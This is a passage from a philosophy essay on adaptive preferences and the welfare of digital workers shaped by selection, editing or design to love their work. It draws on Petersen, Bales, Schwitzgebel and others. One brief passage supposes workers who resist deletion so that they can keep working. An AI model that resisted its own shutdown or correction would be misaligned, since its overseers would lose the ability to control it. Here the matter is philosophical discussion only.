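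The argument doesn't show that disability is never bad for anyone. A critic who has independent evidence of harm, such as constant pain or an early death, isn't begging the question. Such evidence distinguishes the underfed woman from the disabled man. We know from medicine and death rates that hunger harms people, and most hungry people want more food when they believe they can get it. But for a person who can't walk, much of the hardship may come from stairs and employers, and he can want ramps and fair hiring without wanting to be able to walk.

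### Does adaptation explain anything?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, goes further than any of these writers. He argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive, though he takes no stand on whether they are problematic.

Each fault proposed to explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences can also be found in someone who hasn't adapted to anything. If the underfed woman's preference is bad because it leaves her malnourished, then a rich woman's preference for starving herself to look fashionable is bad for the same reason. If the trouble is a hidden influence, a hypnotist could make a person prefer one of a hundred available careers by means she would reject if she knew about them. If the trouble is a false belief, people acquire false beliefs in all sorts of ways. And the child who no longer wants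 to fly has adapted without any of these faults. In every case the other fault seems to explain what is wrong with the preference, and we could drop the word "adaptive" without losing anything.

Many people use the concept of adaptive preference to discount someone's preferences simply because they fit her circumstances. If Dorsey is right, this fit is at most a warning sign. It may lead us to ask whether she has been misinformed, manipulated or deprived, but if we find nothing of the kind, it gives us no further reason to disregard what she wants.

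Eftekhari replied that some adaptive preferences do involve a peculiar error of reasoning. He builds on a distinction between judging an option in a particular respect and judging what to do all things considered. An option's unavailability can properly affect the overall judgement, since there is usually little point in pursuing what one can't have. But it is no reason to change one's view of the option's particular qualities. For example, the fox has no reason to think the grapes are less sweet because he can't reach them.

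*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* gives the example of a buyer choosing between two cars, one that uses less fuel and one with a more elegant interior. She ranks fuel efficiency higher because she has a long commute, but then learns that she can't buy the efficient car. She can sensibly buy the elegant one. But if the efficient car's unavailability leads her to decide that interiors matter more than fuel efficiency, she has made a mistake, because its unavailability is irrelevant to that ranking and her commute is as long as before.

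This lets Eftekhari explain why only some adaptations are suspect. The clerk who stops pursuing a promotion because she can't get it, while still thinking the job is a good one, makes no error. Someone who keeps pursuing a hopeless goal because giving it up would betray values central to her life makes no error either. He calls the suspect preferences only *prima facie* irrational, so there could be other reasons for keeping them.

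Dorsey could answer that the buyer's fault is still bad reasoning, and that she would make the same kind of mistake if she downgraded fuel efficiency because a salesman had flattered her. Eftekhari's best response is probably that the unavailability of the option is part of what goes wrong in his cases, because the buyer wrongly treats it as a reason to downgrade fuel efficiency. Adaptation then belongs in the description of this mistake, even if other mistakes resemble it. But this gives us no reason to distrust preferences that fit someone's options without that mistake.

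We also learn more about a person's reasoning from this error than about her welfare. The buyer may enjoy her elegant car for years, and it would be odd to say she doesn't benefit from it just because she once reasoned badly about upholstery. A girl who never considered going to school hasn't revised any judgement about it, so she hasn't made the error Eftekhari describes. If we think she is missing something, we have to say what it is and why it would be good for her.

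## Whether preferences shaped by selection are adaptive

The contented workers are more like the girl who never thought of going to school than like the fox, because none of them ever talked herself out of wanting something else. But selection can make a population's preferences fit its options, as self-deception did for the fox, without any individual changing its mind. In a valley where all the grapes hang out of reach, and foxes that spend their days jumping for them raise fewer cubs, no fox will want grapes after enough generations.

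Someone who thinks that this history discredits the workers' contentment could argue as follows:

1. Selection fits descendants' preferences to the most competitive way of life.
2. If a process indifferent to a being's good produced its preferences, satisfying them does not show that its life is good.
3. Nothing else makes the workers' lives good.
4. So their satisfaction does not show that their future is good.

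If selection is indifferent to the workers' good, premises 1 and 2 are enough for this conclusion. Premise 3 rules out other grounds for calling their future good. Whether that premise is true depends on what, besides satisfied preferences, can make a life go well.

### Does selection make beings want what is available?

Premise 1 is about wants that help their owners compete, whereas an adaptive preference fits the options a being has. Selection can favour wanting more than is available, because an animal that is never quite satisfied with the food it finds may search harder and leave more young. Economists have modelled the selection of preferences in several ways, and we can check whether the beings selected in their models would be content.

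Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, let population size depend on how people live. In equilibrium, the population is the largest the environment can sustain, and everyone has the preferences with the highest fitness that resources allow. These people save by the "golden rule", the rate of saving that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations. They act as if they were adding up the utility of a typical member of each generation, with no discount for later ones. (The discounting of later generations that Hanson attributed to the paper in 1997 doesn't match its abstract.)

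The result assumes that consumption corresponds to fitness, as Collins (2011) points out in *Consumption and fitness*. That may be reasonable for farmers, because extra food keeps more of their children alive. But uploads' hobbies compete with copying for the same income, so for them we would have to separate spending that leads to copies from spending that doesn't.

One prediction of the model resembles the case of the contented workers. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart suggest harsh environments select for a preference for working and accumulating capital. He also notes that people in rich Western countries save well below the golden-rule rate, so actual human preferences don't fit the model closely.

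The model does not imply that these people are content. When economists say that someone maximises utility, they are usually describing what she chooses, and an anxious miser who never enjoyed a meal could make the same choices. The model's savers also don't want only what they have. They do the best they can with limited resources and would presumably take more if they could.

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that helps an animal choose. A forager decides where to look for fruit, luck affects how much she finds, and her happiness depends on the haul. Selection favours whatever link between haul and happiness leads her to gather the most.

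Rayo and Becker then add two limits. Happiness has a floor and a ceiling, because a brain is finite, and the forager can't tell two options apart if she expects almost the same happiness from each. Under these limits, the best design makes her as happy as possible if her haul reaches a single benchmark and as unhappy as possible if it doesn't. As her perception approaches perfection, the benchmark approaches the average haul from her best choice.

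Suppose, for illustration, that the best path yields 50 fruits a day on average and another yields 48, and that daily yields follow a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 10. With a benchmark of 50, the forager is happy on 50% of days if she takes the best path and about 42% if she takes the other, a difference she might notice. With a benchmark of 20, she is happy on about 99.9% of days on the best path and 99.7% on the other. She would be content almost every day on either path, so her feelings would give her little guidance in choosing between them.

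The benchmark also has to change with conditions. In the simplest version, yesterday's haul is the best predictor of today's, so the forager is happy only when she does better than yesterday. If she and her neighbours face the same weather, the benchmark also includes their average haul, because it helps separate good choices from good luck. In all these versions, her expected happiness is the same in every period, however much she has gathered before.

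If selection built the workers' happiness in this way, it would fluctuate, and with symmetrical luck they would be happy about half the time. The model also gives an evolutionary reason for Sen's distrust of reported happiness, because happiness that resets to local conditions is weak evidence of how good those conditions are.

However, the model may not carry over to digital minds. Rayo and Becker apply it only to traits that evolved among hunter-gatherers and that we still have, and their result depends on both limits. If an agent could detect any difference in expected happiness, however small, every happiness function that rises with output would guide her equally well. She could be blissful on bad days and very slightly more blissful on good ones. A digital mind that compares options to many decimal places might be such an agent. The forager also needs happiness as a guide because her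 surroundings are too complicated for fixed instructions, whereas a worker who repeats one familiar task has few choices to make.

In the third model, preferences do move towards what people already have. Von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, calls preferences adaptive if people value their present situation more, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they were in a different one. For example, if we give coffee mugs to 50 students in a class of 100, the owners will on average value a mug much more than the other students do. More exactly, if someone who is used to *x* prefers *y* to *x*, she will also prefer *y* to *x* once she is used to *y*. This resembles the fox's change of mind, but it doesn't require self-deception.

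Von Weizsäcker argues that such preferences have survival value by considering a man with the opposite tendency, who owns a piano and sells it for €500. Once it is gone, the man values a piano at €700 and buys it back at that price. If somebody then gave him €200, he would be back where he started, even though every step seemed to him an improvement. In practice nobody gives him the €200, and a dealer who knows his habits can profit from him repeatedly. Within his modelling framework, von Weizsäcker proves that preferences are adaptive if and only if no series of improvements leads back to its starting point. He thinks that some people would learn to avoid such losses, and that for most of human history those who suffered them were less likely to survive and have surviving children.

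This argument supports premise 1 less than it seems to. A person whose preferences never change can't fall into the dealer's trap either, and she satisfies von Weizsäcker's definition, since whatever she prefers when she is used to *x* she also prefers when she is used to *y*. A population could therefore be safe from every dealer and still want music it will never be able to afford. Von Weizsäcker also infers that preferences are adaptive from the fact that human behaviour is fairly predictable. Vanberg makes a similar objection to this inference in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, pointing out that other kinds of preference could also make behaviour predictable.

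People with adaptive preferences in this sense needn't be content either, since they can be attached to their way of life and still be dissatisfied with it. Von Weizsäcker says the British, the Germans and the Swiss all complain about their health care systems, yet large majorities in each country would vote against adopting either of the other two. He gives no figures, but the pattern is familiar.

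Premise 1 is plausible if it means that selection spreads wants that lead to competitive behaviour. But none of the models shows that beings will come to want only what is available to them, or be happy with it. Even Hanson, who expects our descendants to value reproduction above all, added to *On Evolved Values* that there may be many equilibria. In some, reproducing as much as possible might also serve other values, though he thought such an equilibrium would be hard to maintain. The contented workers are only one of many populations that selection might produce.

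### Does an indifferent origin discredit a preference?

If selection does produce these descendants, Premise 2 implies that their satisfaction tells us little about how good their lives are, because selection would have made them love whatever helped their kind to multiply.

Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, say much the same about humans. Economists usually take people's preferences as given and judge how well a society is doing by how far people can satisfy them. Burnham and Phelan object that natural selection shaped all human emotions to make us reproduce more than our rivals, so this method reveals little about whether a society is doing well. They ask, for example, whether a good society should reduce a behaviour that causes unbearable pain, and whether it should encourage one that makes all of a person's problems seem to disappear. However, they don't think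 biology can supply a better standard.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024) explain it in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, if selection would have made the workers enthusiastic about their task whether or not it was good for them, their enthusiasm is no evidence that the task is good for them. Read this way, premise 2 is fairly modest, because it doesn't imply that the workers' lives are bad.

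A desire theorist will reject the comparison with the pill. Whether a tree is native to Australia doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But on a desire theory, getting what she wants is what makes the worker's life good, so there is no separate fact about her good that her desires could get wrong. Dale and Saad make a related point about etiquette. We could easily have had different manners if our attitudes had been different, but this doesn't debunk our manners, because our attitudes determine the rules of etiquette.

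Premise 2 therefore matters only to someone who already thinks that things can be good or bad for the workers regardless of what they want. Such a person might otherwise have treated the workers' enthusiasm as evidence, as many people treat disabled people's testimony about their own lives. Premise 2 would give her a reason to trust the workers' enthusiasm less.

Selection also produces some preferences that serve a being's own good. An animal that enjoyed injuring itself or never felt hungry would leave few descendants, so our wants track our health and safety fairly well, at least until we are past the age of having children. This connection could be much weaker for a digital worker, because her owner can replace her with a fresh copy as soon as she wears out.

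### Human love and play

If premise 2 discredits the workers' love of work, it also seems to discredit our love for our children. Rayo and Becker list the well-being of friends and kin among the goals that probably helped our ancestors reproduce, alongside wealth, health and sex. Play and art may have a similar history. If a father wants above all for his daughter to thrive, and she does, premise 2 implies that getting his wish doesn't show that his life is good.

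This companion argument is also a problem for anyone who uses premise 2 to criticise the workers' future. Such a critic needs a standard by which the workers' lives are poor, but selection helped produce her own conviction that love and play are worth having.

The companion argument doesn't show that the workers' lives are good. But anyone who accepts premise 2 must either also doubt what human satisfaction shows, as Burnham and Phelan do, or find a relevant difference between us and the workers. Dale and Saad mention that some philosophers reject debunking arguments because they would discredit too much. It may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up a large part of what we believe. Other philosophers apply debunking arguments selectively. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, hold that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not universal benevolence.

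One possible difference is that humans can reflect on what they want. Selection probably gave us a taste for revenge as well as a capacity for love, and many people who have thought about both have rejected revenge and kept love. To do this, they needed other values to weigh revenge against, such as sympathy for the other person or the wish for a quiet life. A contented worker has no other desire to weigh against her love of work, so her endorsement of it is weaker evidence than ours.

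But our sympathy and our wish for a quiet life evolved too. The most ambitious debunking argument Dale and Saad discuss implies that we know of no way to get from our present values to a mostly correct set. If so, comparing our values with one another might make them more consistent without making them more accurate. Reflection helps only if some of the values we start with deserve some trust. A critic who accepts that some human values do has to explain why the worker's one value deserves none.

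Another reply is that culture, as well as genes, shaped love and play. A commenter under *On Evolved Values* objected that human cultures have varied much more than human genes, and too quickly for evolution to explain. Von Weizsäcker adds that a society may keep an established cultural trait even if an alternative would have more survival value. Genetic selection may therefore have shaped wedding songs or chess much less than it shaped hunger.

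However, escaping genetic selection doesn't make a process any more likely to serve our good. A custom can spread because conquerors impose it or because children copy whatever adults do. Hanson also expects selection to act on combinations of genes and culture, so that habits that reduce a group's reproduction eventually decline.

The best version of the reply is that parents and teachers often choose what to pass on because they think it will make a child's life better. A mother who teaches her son to love the piano is trying to do him good, whereas selection isn't trying to do anything for the workers. This gives some of our preferences a better history than theirs. But the mother judges what is good for him by values she got from her own genes and upbringing, so this history can reassure us only if we already trust her judgement.

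Most people would probably reply more simply that love is worth having and endless repetition isn't. On this view, a preference with a bad history can still be for something good, just as the belief about baobab trees could be true despite the pill.

But this reply makes selection irrelevant to the critic's objection. If our satisfaction is worth something because love is valuable, then the workers' satisfaction is flawed because their task isn't valuable, and a worker who came to love the same task through years of free thought would be no better off.

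The critic also has to say how she knows that love is worth having. Sharon Street, whose argument Dale and Saad summarise, sees no reason to think that knowing truths about value would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, so she thinks it very unlikely that selection led us to them. The critic can answer that everyone has to start from something that seems true, and that we can be more confident that love makes lives better than we can be that an indifferent origin discredits a preference. This seems a fair answer, but it relies on a direct judgement about love and repetitive work, which the critic could have made without mentioning selection.

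### Testing the workers' preferences

The critic might still hope to use one of the established tests for adaptive preferences to show that something is wrong with how the workers came to want only work. Suppose selection produced the workers entirely by replacement, competition left no resources for anything but work, and the workers know this.

| Test | Question | The contented workers | Result |
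|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Did she turn against something she wanted because she couldn't have it? | No, they never wanted anything else | Pass |
| Colburn | Does the preference depend on an influence that works only while she is unaware of it? | No, they know why they want to work and still want to | Pass |
| Bruckner | Would she endorse the preference on reflection? | Yes, they have no other desire that counts against it | Pass |
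| Khader, condition 1 | Is the preference inconsistent with basic flourishing? | Yes, if flourishing requires things like friendship | Probably fail |
| Khader, condition 2 | Did she form it in conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing? | Yes, if flourishing requires more than work | Probably fail |
| Khader, condition 3 | Might she be persuaded to change it in better conditions? | Probably not, because nothing else appeals to them | Pass |

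The workers' preference for work also does not tend to reverse, as Elster says adaptive preferences do. If we gave them a month's wages and free concert tickets, they would go on working.

Preferences shaped by selection pass Colburn's test because someone can learn where they came from and still hold them. A mother who reads that selection made her love her baby doesn't love him any less. Likewise, a worker who learned why selection favored her kind could still work as eagerly as before.

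Khader requires all three of her conditions to be met. The workers' preference fails the third because it is so deeply built in that better circumstances can't change it. On her account, then, it is not an adaptive preference of the troubling kind, even if it is incompatible with basic flourishing.

Small changes to the example would alter these results. Suppose one worker heard music during a trial run and liked it, then decided it was only noise after her owner cut off the supply. She would fail Elster's test. If another kept working only because of a signal that would stop affecting her once she noticed it, she would fail Colburn's. If a third had a dormant interest in company, which might wake after a few weeks with friendly colleagues, she would probably meet all three of Khader's conditions. Each test detects something in the worker's own history or character. When values change by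 replacement, all the change happens between one individual and the next, so no individual has a history like the fox's.

One could try to fix this by testing the history of the whole population and discounting any preference that is common only because beings with other preferences died out. The workers would fail this test, but so would nearly everyone who dislikes rotten meat, since ancestors who enjoyed it were more likely to die young. That history doesn't make the dislike any less good for us. This fits Dorsey's view that a preference is never bad because it is adaptive.

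The workers' preferences plainly fail only content tests, such as Nussbaum's list of central capabilities and the first of Khader's conditions. Even these tests need some adjustment, because Nussbaum drew up her list for human beings. A defender of the workers could say that friendship is not part of flourishing for a mind that cannot form attachments, just as flying is not part of flourishing for us.

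### When an earlier self wanted something else

Modification differs from selection because an upload who edits out her love of music loses something she wanted. Whether her new preference passes the process tests depends on how the edit was made. If she chose it openly, to spare herself a longing she couldn't satisfy, the edit resembles the Stoic character planning that Elster accepted. If her employer adjusted her tastes a little each month while she thought she was growing up, and she would have resisted had she noticed, the new preference probably fails Colburn's test.

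Elster's mark of reversal helps little here. A partial edit might leave some of her old longing for concerts, which would return if she could afford them again. A thorough edit leaves no longing to return, so the resulting preference looks less adaptive even though she has lost more.

The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo suggests a way to object to such a change without calling the later preference a mistake. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), she argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad for her from another. Some experiences change people so deeply that they change what would benefit them. Afterwards, what someone has adapted to wanting may be better for her than the alternative. But a different change might still have been better for her earlier self.

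Suppose two edits would have kept the upload employed. One removes every interest except work, while the other sharpens her concentration and leaves her love of music alone. Her employer offered only the first, and she accepted it. A concert would now do her no good, and if we forced her old tastes back on her, we would be acting against the only thing she wants. But judged by what she wanted before the edit, the gentler edit would have been better. This gives us a strong reason to make sure uploads have the gentler option, and a much weaker reason to undo the harsher edit afterward.

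Terlazzo thinks both of her claims hold on all the main theories of welfare. A hedonist could say that work now gives the upload more pleasure than music would, but that the gentler edit would have led to more pleasure still. An objective-list theorist could say that skilled work is the best thing still open to the upload, but that she could have had music and friends as well. Terlazzo's objection doesn't apply to workers who came about by replacement, because they have no earlier selves who could have undergone a better change.

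Von Weizsäcker also considers preferences before and after a change, but he gives more weight to where the change leads. Suppose someone moves from one situation to another in small steps, each an improvement by the preferences she has at that point. He thinks we can then regard the last situation as in a sense better than the first, even if she would have refused to move there directly. His theory is about tastes that change with what people consume, but by the same reasoning the upload's step-by-step edits could count as an improvement.

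Vanberg doubts that people always prefer such a path to staying where they are, and mentions drinking and smoking as habits people can acquire in this way. He also warns that an economist who treats the end of the path as truly better could justify forcing people to go there at once. The upload's employer could use the same reasoning to impose the whole edit overnight, arguing that she would have agreed to it in stages and will be glad of it in the morning. On Terlazzo's view, the employer may be right that she will be glad and that her new life will suit her, but her objection from the night before would still stand.

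## Beings designed to want their role

If an employer builds a new mind that loves its work from the start, the mind has no earlier self who could have objected. Philosophers have argued about such cases for about twenty years, mostly by asking whether it would be wrong to create artificial servants who enjoy serving. Many critics grant that the servants would be happy, so they must explain what else could be wrong. Some find fault with the maker, and others with the being he makes. The difference matters for the contented workers because selection could produce them without anyone intending it.

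### Petersen's defence

In *The ethics of robot servitude*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2007) defends making robots who are persons, with intelligence like ours and a full claim to moral respect, but who want by design to do jobs that we dislike. One of them might find the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as humans find an orgasm. Petersen takes slavery to involve forcing someone to work against her will, so he doesn't count a robot who has loved laundry from the beginning as a slave. If it ever reasoned itself out of that love, it would be free to leave, because nobody can own a person. He also thinks it is plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires that she would have rejected.

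Petersen compares the robot to a retriever. Breeders gave retrievers their love of fetching, and it would be kinder to throw one a stick than to stop it from fetching. He thinks making the dog as intelligent as a person without changing its desires would not obviously make a difference. Humans would find a life of fetching unfulfilling only because we don't love to fetch.

In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. He starts with an ordinary human, then considers people who especially enjoy mathematics, people who love helping others and finally people who love doing laundry. At each step he asks what reason we have to stop, and he finds no convincing one.

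One of Petersen's arguments compares design with selection. Suppose in hundreds of millions of years natural selection has given humans a much stronger love of art or science. It would be odd to say they were less free than we are. But the Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of one of them today. If the duplicate were less free than the original, freedom would depend on how a person came into existence even when the result was the same, which he finds hard to believe. Equally, if a designed servant has a defect that doesn't depend on her history, an exact duplicate produced by selection has it too.

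In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) restates Petersen's case using dishwashing instead of laundry. A man might find on reflection that he doesn't mind washing dishes all day, even enjoys it a little, and earns enough for his modest wants. If he can reasonably choose that life, the argument goes, then perhaps we could reasonably design an AI that would reflect in a similar way and reach the same conclusion.

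Petersen also considers the objection that such a life is unfulfilling. He replies that a laundry lover who had tried both might prefer laundry to Shakespeare. Even if her life is less fulfilling than a sculptor's, he thinks we may create her as well as the sculptor. He argues that if it were wrong to create any worthwhile life that wasn't the best possible, we would have to prevent the births of dolphins. But he accepts that it may be wrong to create her instead of the sculptor. This concession matters for the contented workers, because selection makes them common at other people's expense. If they use resources that would have supported people with wider interests, Petersen's defence of adding worthwhile lives doesn't apply to them.

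Petersen ends by admitting that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that designing beings to want their role is "ethically fishy". He gives the feeling little weight because people's gut reactions to those unlike themselves have so often been wrong.

### Slavery, dependence and manipulation

Mark Walker had already objected in 2006 that such servants would be slaves. He imagined a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, who is satisfied only when looking after your children and begs you for the chance to do it. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Walker calls her a "happy slave" because her makers have robbed her of the ability to choose and carry out her own plan of life. Petersen replies that she is pursuing her own ends as well as ours, so we are not treating her merely as a means. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, agrees with Walker that something is wrong, but thinks ownership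 and force can't be the reason, since a willing servant would serve without either.

Maciej Musiał objected in 2017 that a designed person depends on her designer in a way that no child depends on its parents. The philosopher John Danaher explains the argument in *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019). Parents have plans for their children too, but a child can usually object by the time it learns of them. A designer's plans are part of the designed person before she can object, so they are much harder to reject. For example, Danaher is shorter than he would like to be, but nobody intended that, whereas someone whose parents had chosen her height would know that she was living up to their expectations. Musiał thinks this makes it harder for her to be the author of her own life, and makes her unequal both to her designer and to people whom nobody designed.

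Danaher doubts that chance makes us any freer. On his view, my desires aren't more truly mine just because I can't identify a person behind them. He adds that anyone who could design people could probably also reprogram them, so a servant who disliked her purpose could get rid of it. This reply is weaker for a being who wants nothing else, because she would have no reason to ask for the change. Danaher concedes that it would be questionable to create a person who really wants to do your ironing. He would prefer that designers give new people intelligence and imagination and let them decide what to do.

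In *We should not make human-like AI*, Pruss (2026) objects even to this. People make artefacts to serve their own purposes, and he argues that making a person for a purpose treats her as a mere means, even if the purpose is for her to live a free life of her own. He thinks nobody has the right to decide another person's basic purposes. This argument applies equally to building contented workers and building Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, so we can't use it to decide whether the workers or the agents have the better life.

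In 2019, Bartek Chomanski objected to the maker's character. He thinks that whoever designs a being to serve displays the vice of manipulativeness, even if the being keeps its autonomy and nobody is worse off overall. Musiał later argued, in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, that this objection changes the whole discussion and applies to many more kinds of artificial person than earlier writers had recognised.

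### Bales on autonomy

Bales describes a servant designed to avoid the usual objections. It is roughly as sophisticated as a human, takes joy in its service, never has to do anything immoral and could leave whenever it liked. It has wanted to serve since it came into existence, and it wants nothing else. Bales argues that creating this servant would still impair its autonomy, meaning its ability to govern itself.

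One problem is that all the servant's desires derive from someone else's. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though even she presumably has some desires of her own. Bales notes that this argument doesn't apply to a robot that wants to fold laundry whether or not anyone else wants it folded.

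Another problem is where the servant's desires come from. Everyone's desires have outside causes, and Bales doubts that deliberate design is always objectionable. But a maker who designs someone to want to fulfill his wishes treats her as a tool, which Bales thinks disrespects her agency. He contrasts this with a "cosmic accident" that left AIs wanting to serve us.

Bales also discusses a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises the easygoing Beth to make her as industrious as Ann. The two women end up much alike, but it is natural to think that Ann is autonomous and that Beth no longer is. This judgment depends on how Beth got her desires, as do the process tests for adaptive preferences. As Bales reads Mele, a desire that someone has had since she was created is also compelled if she is practically unable to shed it. The willing servant has only desires that it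 can't shed. Humans may have a few desires like this, such as those for food and warmth, but we have many others that we can shed or that develop later.

Bales argues that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, so the non-identity argument does not by itself excuse the servant's maker. If a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier, he may wrong her even if she ends up no worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. Bales thinks this would be wrong even if the child would be better off as a slave than never existing. Following the philosopher Smolkin, he suggests that we wrong people if we create them without some of the central goods that flourishing requires, and he counts autonomy among them. But he worries that he may be anthropomorphising, since autonomy might matter only for beings with a psychology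 like ours.

### Schwitzgebel on self-respect

Schwitzgebel agrees with much of this, but his own objection is that a being made to serve lacks self-respect. He begins with Klara, an "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Her manufacturer made her utterly devoted to a disabled girl called Josie. She would gladly give her life to improve Josie's even modestly, and at the end of the novel she stands in a junkyard, serenely satisfied with her years of service. Nobody is unhappy because she exists. Schwitzgebel still calls her creation an atrocity, though a "beautiful, pleasant" one, because she can't value herself as Josie's equal.

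A cruder example comes from *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* by Douglas Adams, in which a cow recommends parts of its body to diners. One diner argues that it is better to eat an animal that wants to be eaten than one that doesn't, and orders steaks. The cow cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Schwitzgebel thinks the cow's eagerness may make the scene more disturbing, because the cow doesn't see that its life is worth more than a meal.

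By self-respect, Schwitzgebel means recognising one's own moral worth. He gives three arguments that this is good in itself:

1. Imagine changing Klara as little as possible so that she recognises her own worth, and ignore any further effects. The world seems better for the change. If we imagine taking that recognition away from someone who has it, something important seems to be lost.
2. It is good in itself to recognise the worth of other people, and it would be odd if this applied to everyone except oneself. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and then realise that one of them is you. It would be strange to decide that this passenger alone deserves no respect.
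3. Most ethical traditions apart from utilitarianism already value self-respect. Kantians hold that we must not treat ourselves as mere means, and Aristotle considered proper pride a virtue.

Schwitzgebel admits that the first argument has no force for people who don't share his intuition. The second argument starts from common ground, but someone who values respect for others only for its effects can value self-respect the same way. Schwitzgebel also concedes that a world with vast numbers of delighted AI slaves would probably be good by classical utilitarian standards, since it would contain a lot of pleasure and very little suffering. He expects that he and the classical utilitarians "will probably just have to disagree".

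*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) offers a different account of respect, in which communities confer personhood on AIs. Respecting an AI then means giving proper weight to that status, its designed capabilities, its assigned role and any rights that come with them. If the same standard applies to self-respect, Klara is harder to fault, because she takes her role very seriously. But a community could then make servility respectable just by assigning someone a servile role, which Schwitzgebel objects to.

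In earlier work with Mara Garza, Schwitzgebel also objected to the comparison with the human dishwasher. The dishwasher had, or should have had, a long childhood in which to explore his values and perhaps reject those his parents and society preferred. Schwitzgebel and Garza want AI persons to have a similar period before they commit themselves to washing dishes. The AI must be able to reach a different conclusion, because even a very long period of exploration would make no difference to a mind that could only ever be attracted to dishes.

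### If nobody designed the workers

Suppose two workers are exactly alike. An engineer designed one to love her work, while unplanned selection produced the other. Many objections to the first case don't apply to the second.

If the second worker works for herself and keeps what she earns, she has no master, so she isn't a slave. If someone owns her, we can object to the owner regardless of where her desires came from. Musiał's objection doesn't apply either, because she isn't living up to anyone's expectations and has no designer with whom she could be unequal. Nobody has manipulated her or chosen her purposes, so Chomanski and Pruss would have nobody to criticise. Bales himself says only an agent can show disrespect, so his complaint about disrespect also doesn't apply.

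These objections might partly return if someone could have steered selection. A government that left selection alone because it wanted cheap labour would bear some responsibility for the workers' narrow lives, though its fault would be better described as greed or neglect than as manipulation. But Pruss's argument also makes it harder to demand that governments steer selection, because a government that limited copying so that future minds would love music would be influencing their basic purposes for its own reasons. That would be a weaker influence than design, since the government would only be changing which kinds of mind became common.

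There is also no sharp line between selection and design. Breeders produced retrievers by choosing which dogs would mate, without specifying any dog's desires. If every owner copies his most eager workers and deletes the others, nobody plans what the population will become, but each owner knows which desires he is multiplying. Chomanski could fairly call that manipulative. The objections to the maker fully disappear only if nobody makes such choices, for example because uploads copy themselves for their own reasons and the less productive ones gradually run out of money.

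Part of Bales's case against the servant applies even if nobody made it. Beings whose every desire derived from someone else's would be servile however they had come about. Selection might produce such beings if the surest way to have descendants were to please whoever controls reproduction. The contented workers are different, because they want the work itself. Mele's condition is a bigger problem for them. If our desire for food can be compelled even though nobody gave it to us, so can a desire that comes from selection, and the workers have no other desires that they could shed. A defender might reply that a worker who does exactly what she wants and endorses it is governing herself as well as anyone could. Whether she is missing something then depends on whether the ability to want other things is good for a being who would never use it.

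The objection about self-respect depends even less on there being a maker. Schwitzgebel writes that failing to recognise one's own worth is "a flaw regardless of whether it is innate" or learned. If selection produced an exact duplicate of Klara, the duplicate would undervalue herself just as much as Klara does, though nobody would have committed an atrocity. The objection is therefore to the future itself, and applies even if nobody did wrong in bringing it about.

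### Do the contented workers lack self-respect?

Unlike Klara, who puts Josie far above herself, a contented worker could know that she matters as much as anyone. Schwitzgebel says that a self-respecting robot employee would quit if conditions became bad enough and wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. A contented worker could similarly refuse to hand over her task to someone else who wanted it.

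A worker who wants to do the work herself has a reason to resist deletion, but one who only wants it done might gladly delete herself whenever a fresh copy would be slightly faster. Selection could favour the second attitude, because a trait can spread through a worker's copies even if it shortens her own life. Schwitzgebel thinks it can be admirable for a soldier to die to save a child's life, but a mistake to die to save a child's left hand. By that standard, a worker who died for a tiny gain in output would have as little self-respect as Adams's cow.

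Even a worker who resists deletion may do so only because it would stop her working. Schwitzgebel says that Klara has the cognitive capacity to value herself as an equal but lacks the emotional capacity. The worker might likewise judge correctly that she matters but not care. Bales holds that recognising one's own value requires both believing in it and responding to it in the right way. If someone humiliated the worker without interrupting her work, she wouldn't mind. A critic could see this as a failure to respond to her own worth, though people have often admired Stoics for the same indifference to insults.

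Schwitzgebel's second argument suggests a different problem. If the workers want nothing but work, they don't care about one another either. Such a worker isn't servile, because she treats herself no worse than anyone else. But by Schwitzgebel's standards, failing to recognise anybody's worth would be a serious flaw. She might still recognise it in a limited way, by believing that the others matter and never interfering with them.

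We can avoid most of these problems by changing the example slightly. Suppose every worker values herself as an equal, respects the others and would go on strike if anyone mistreated her, but otherwise still wants only to work. Schwitzgebel would presumably regard this as a great improvement. But many people who found the workers' world bleak would probably still find it bleak.

Schwitzgebel's example of a self-respecting employee is Cam, who has cleaned up after students in a university cafeteria since he graduated in the 1980s and has never wanted a more prestigious job. Cam enjoys his small part in the life of the university, and Schwitzgebel sees no lack of self-respect in him. But Cam also stops professors for short intellectual conversations, reads in the evenings and spends his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. If he wanted only to clean, he could respect himself just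 as much, but most of us would think there was less in his life.

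## What an objective list finds missing

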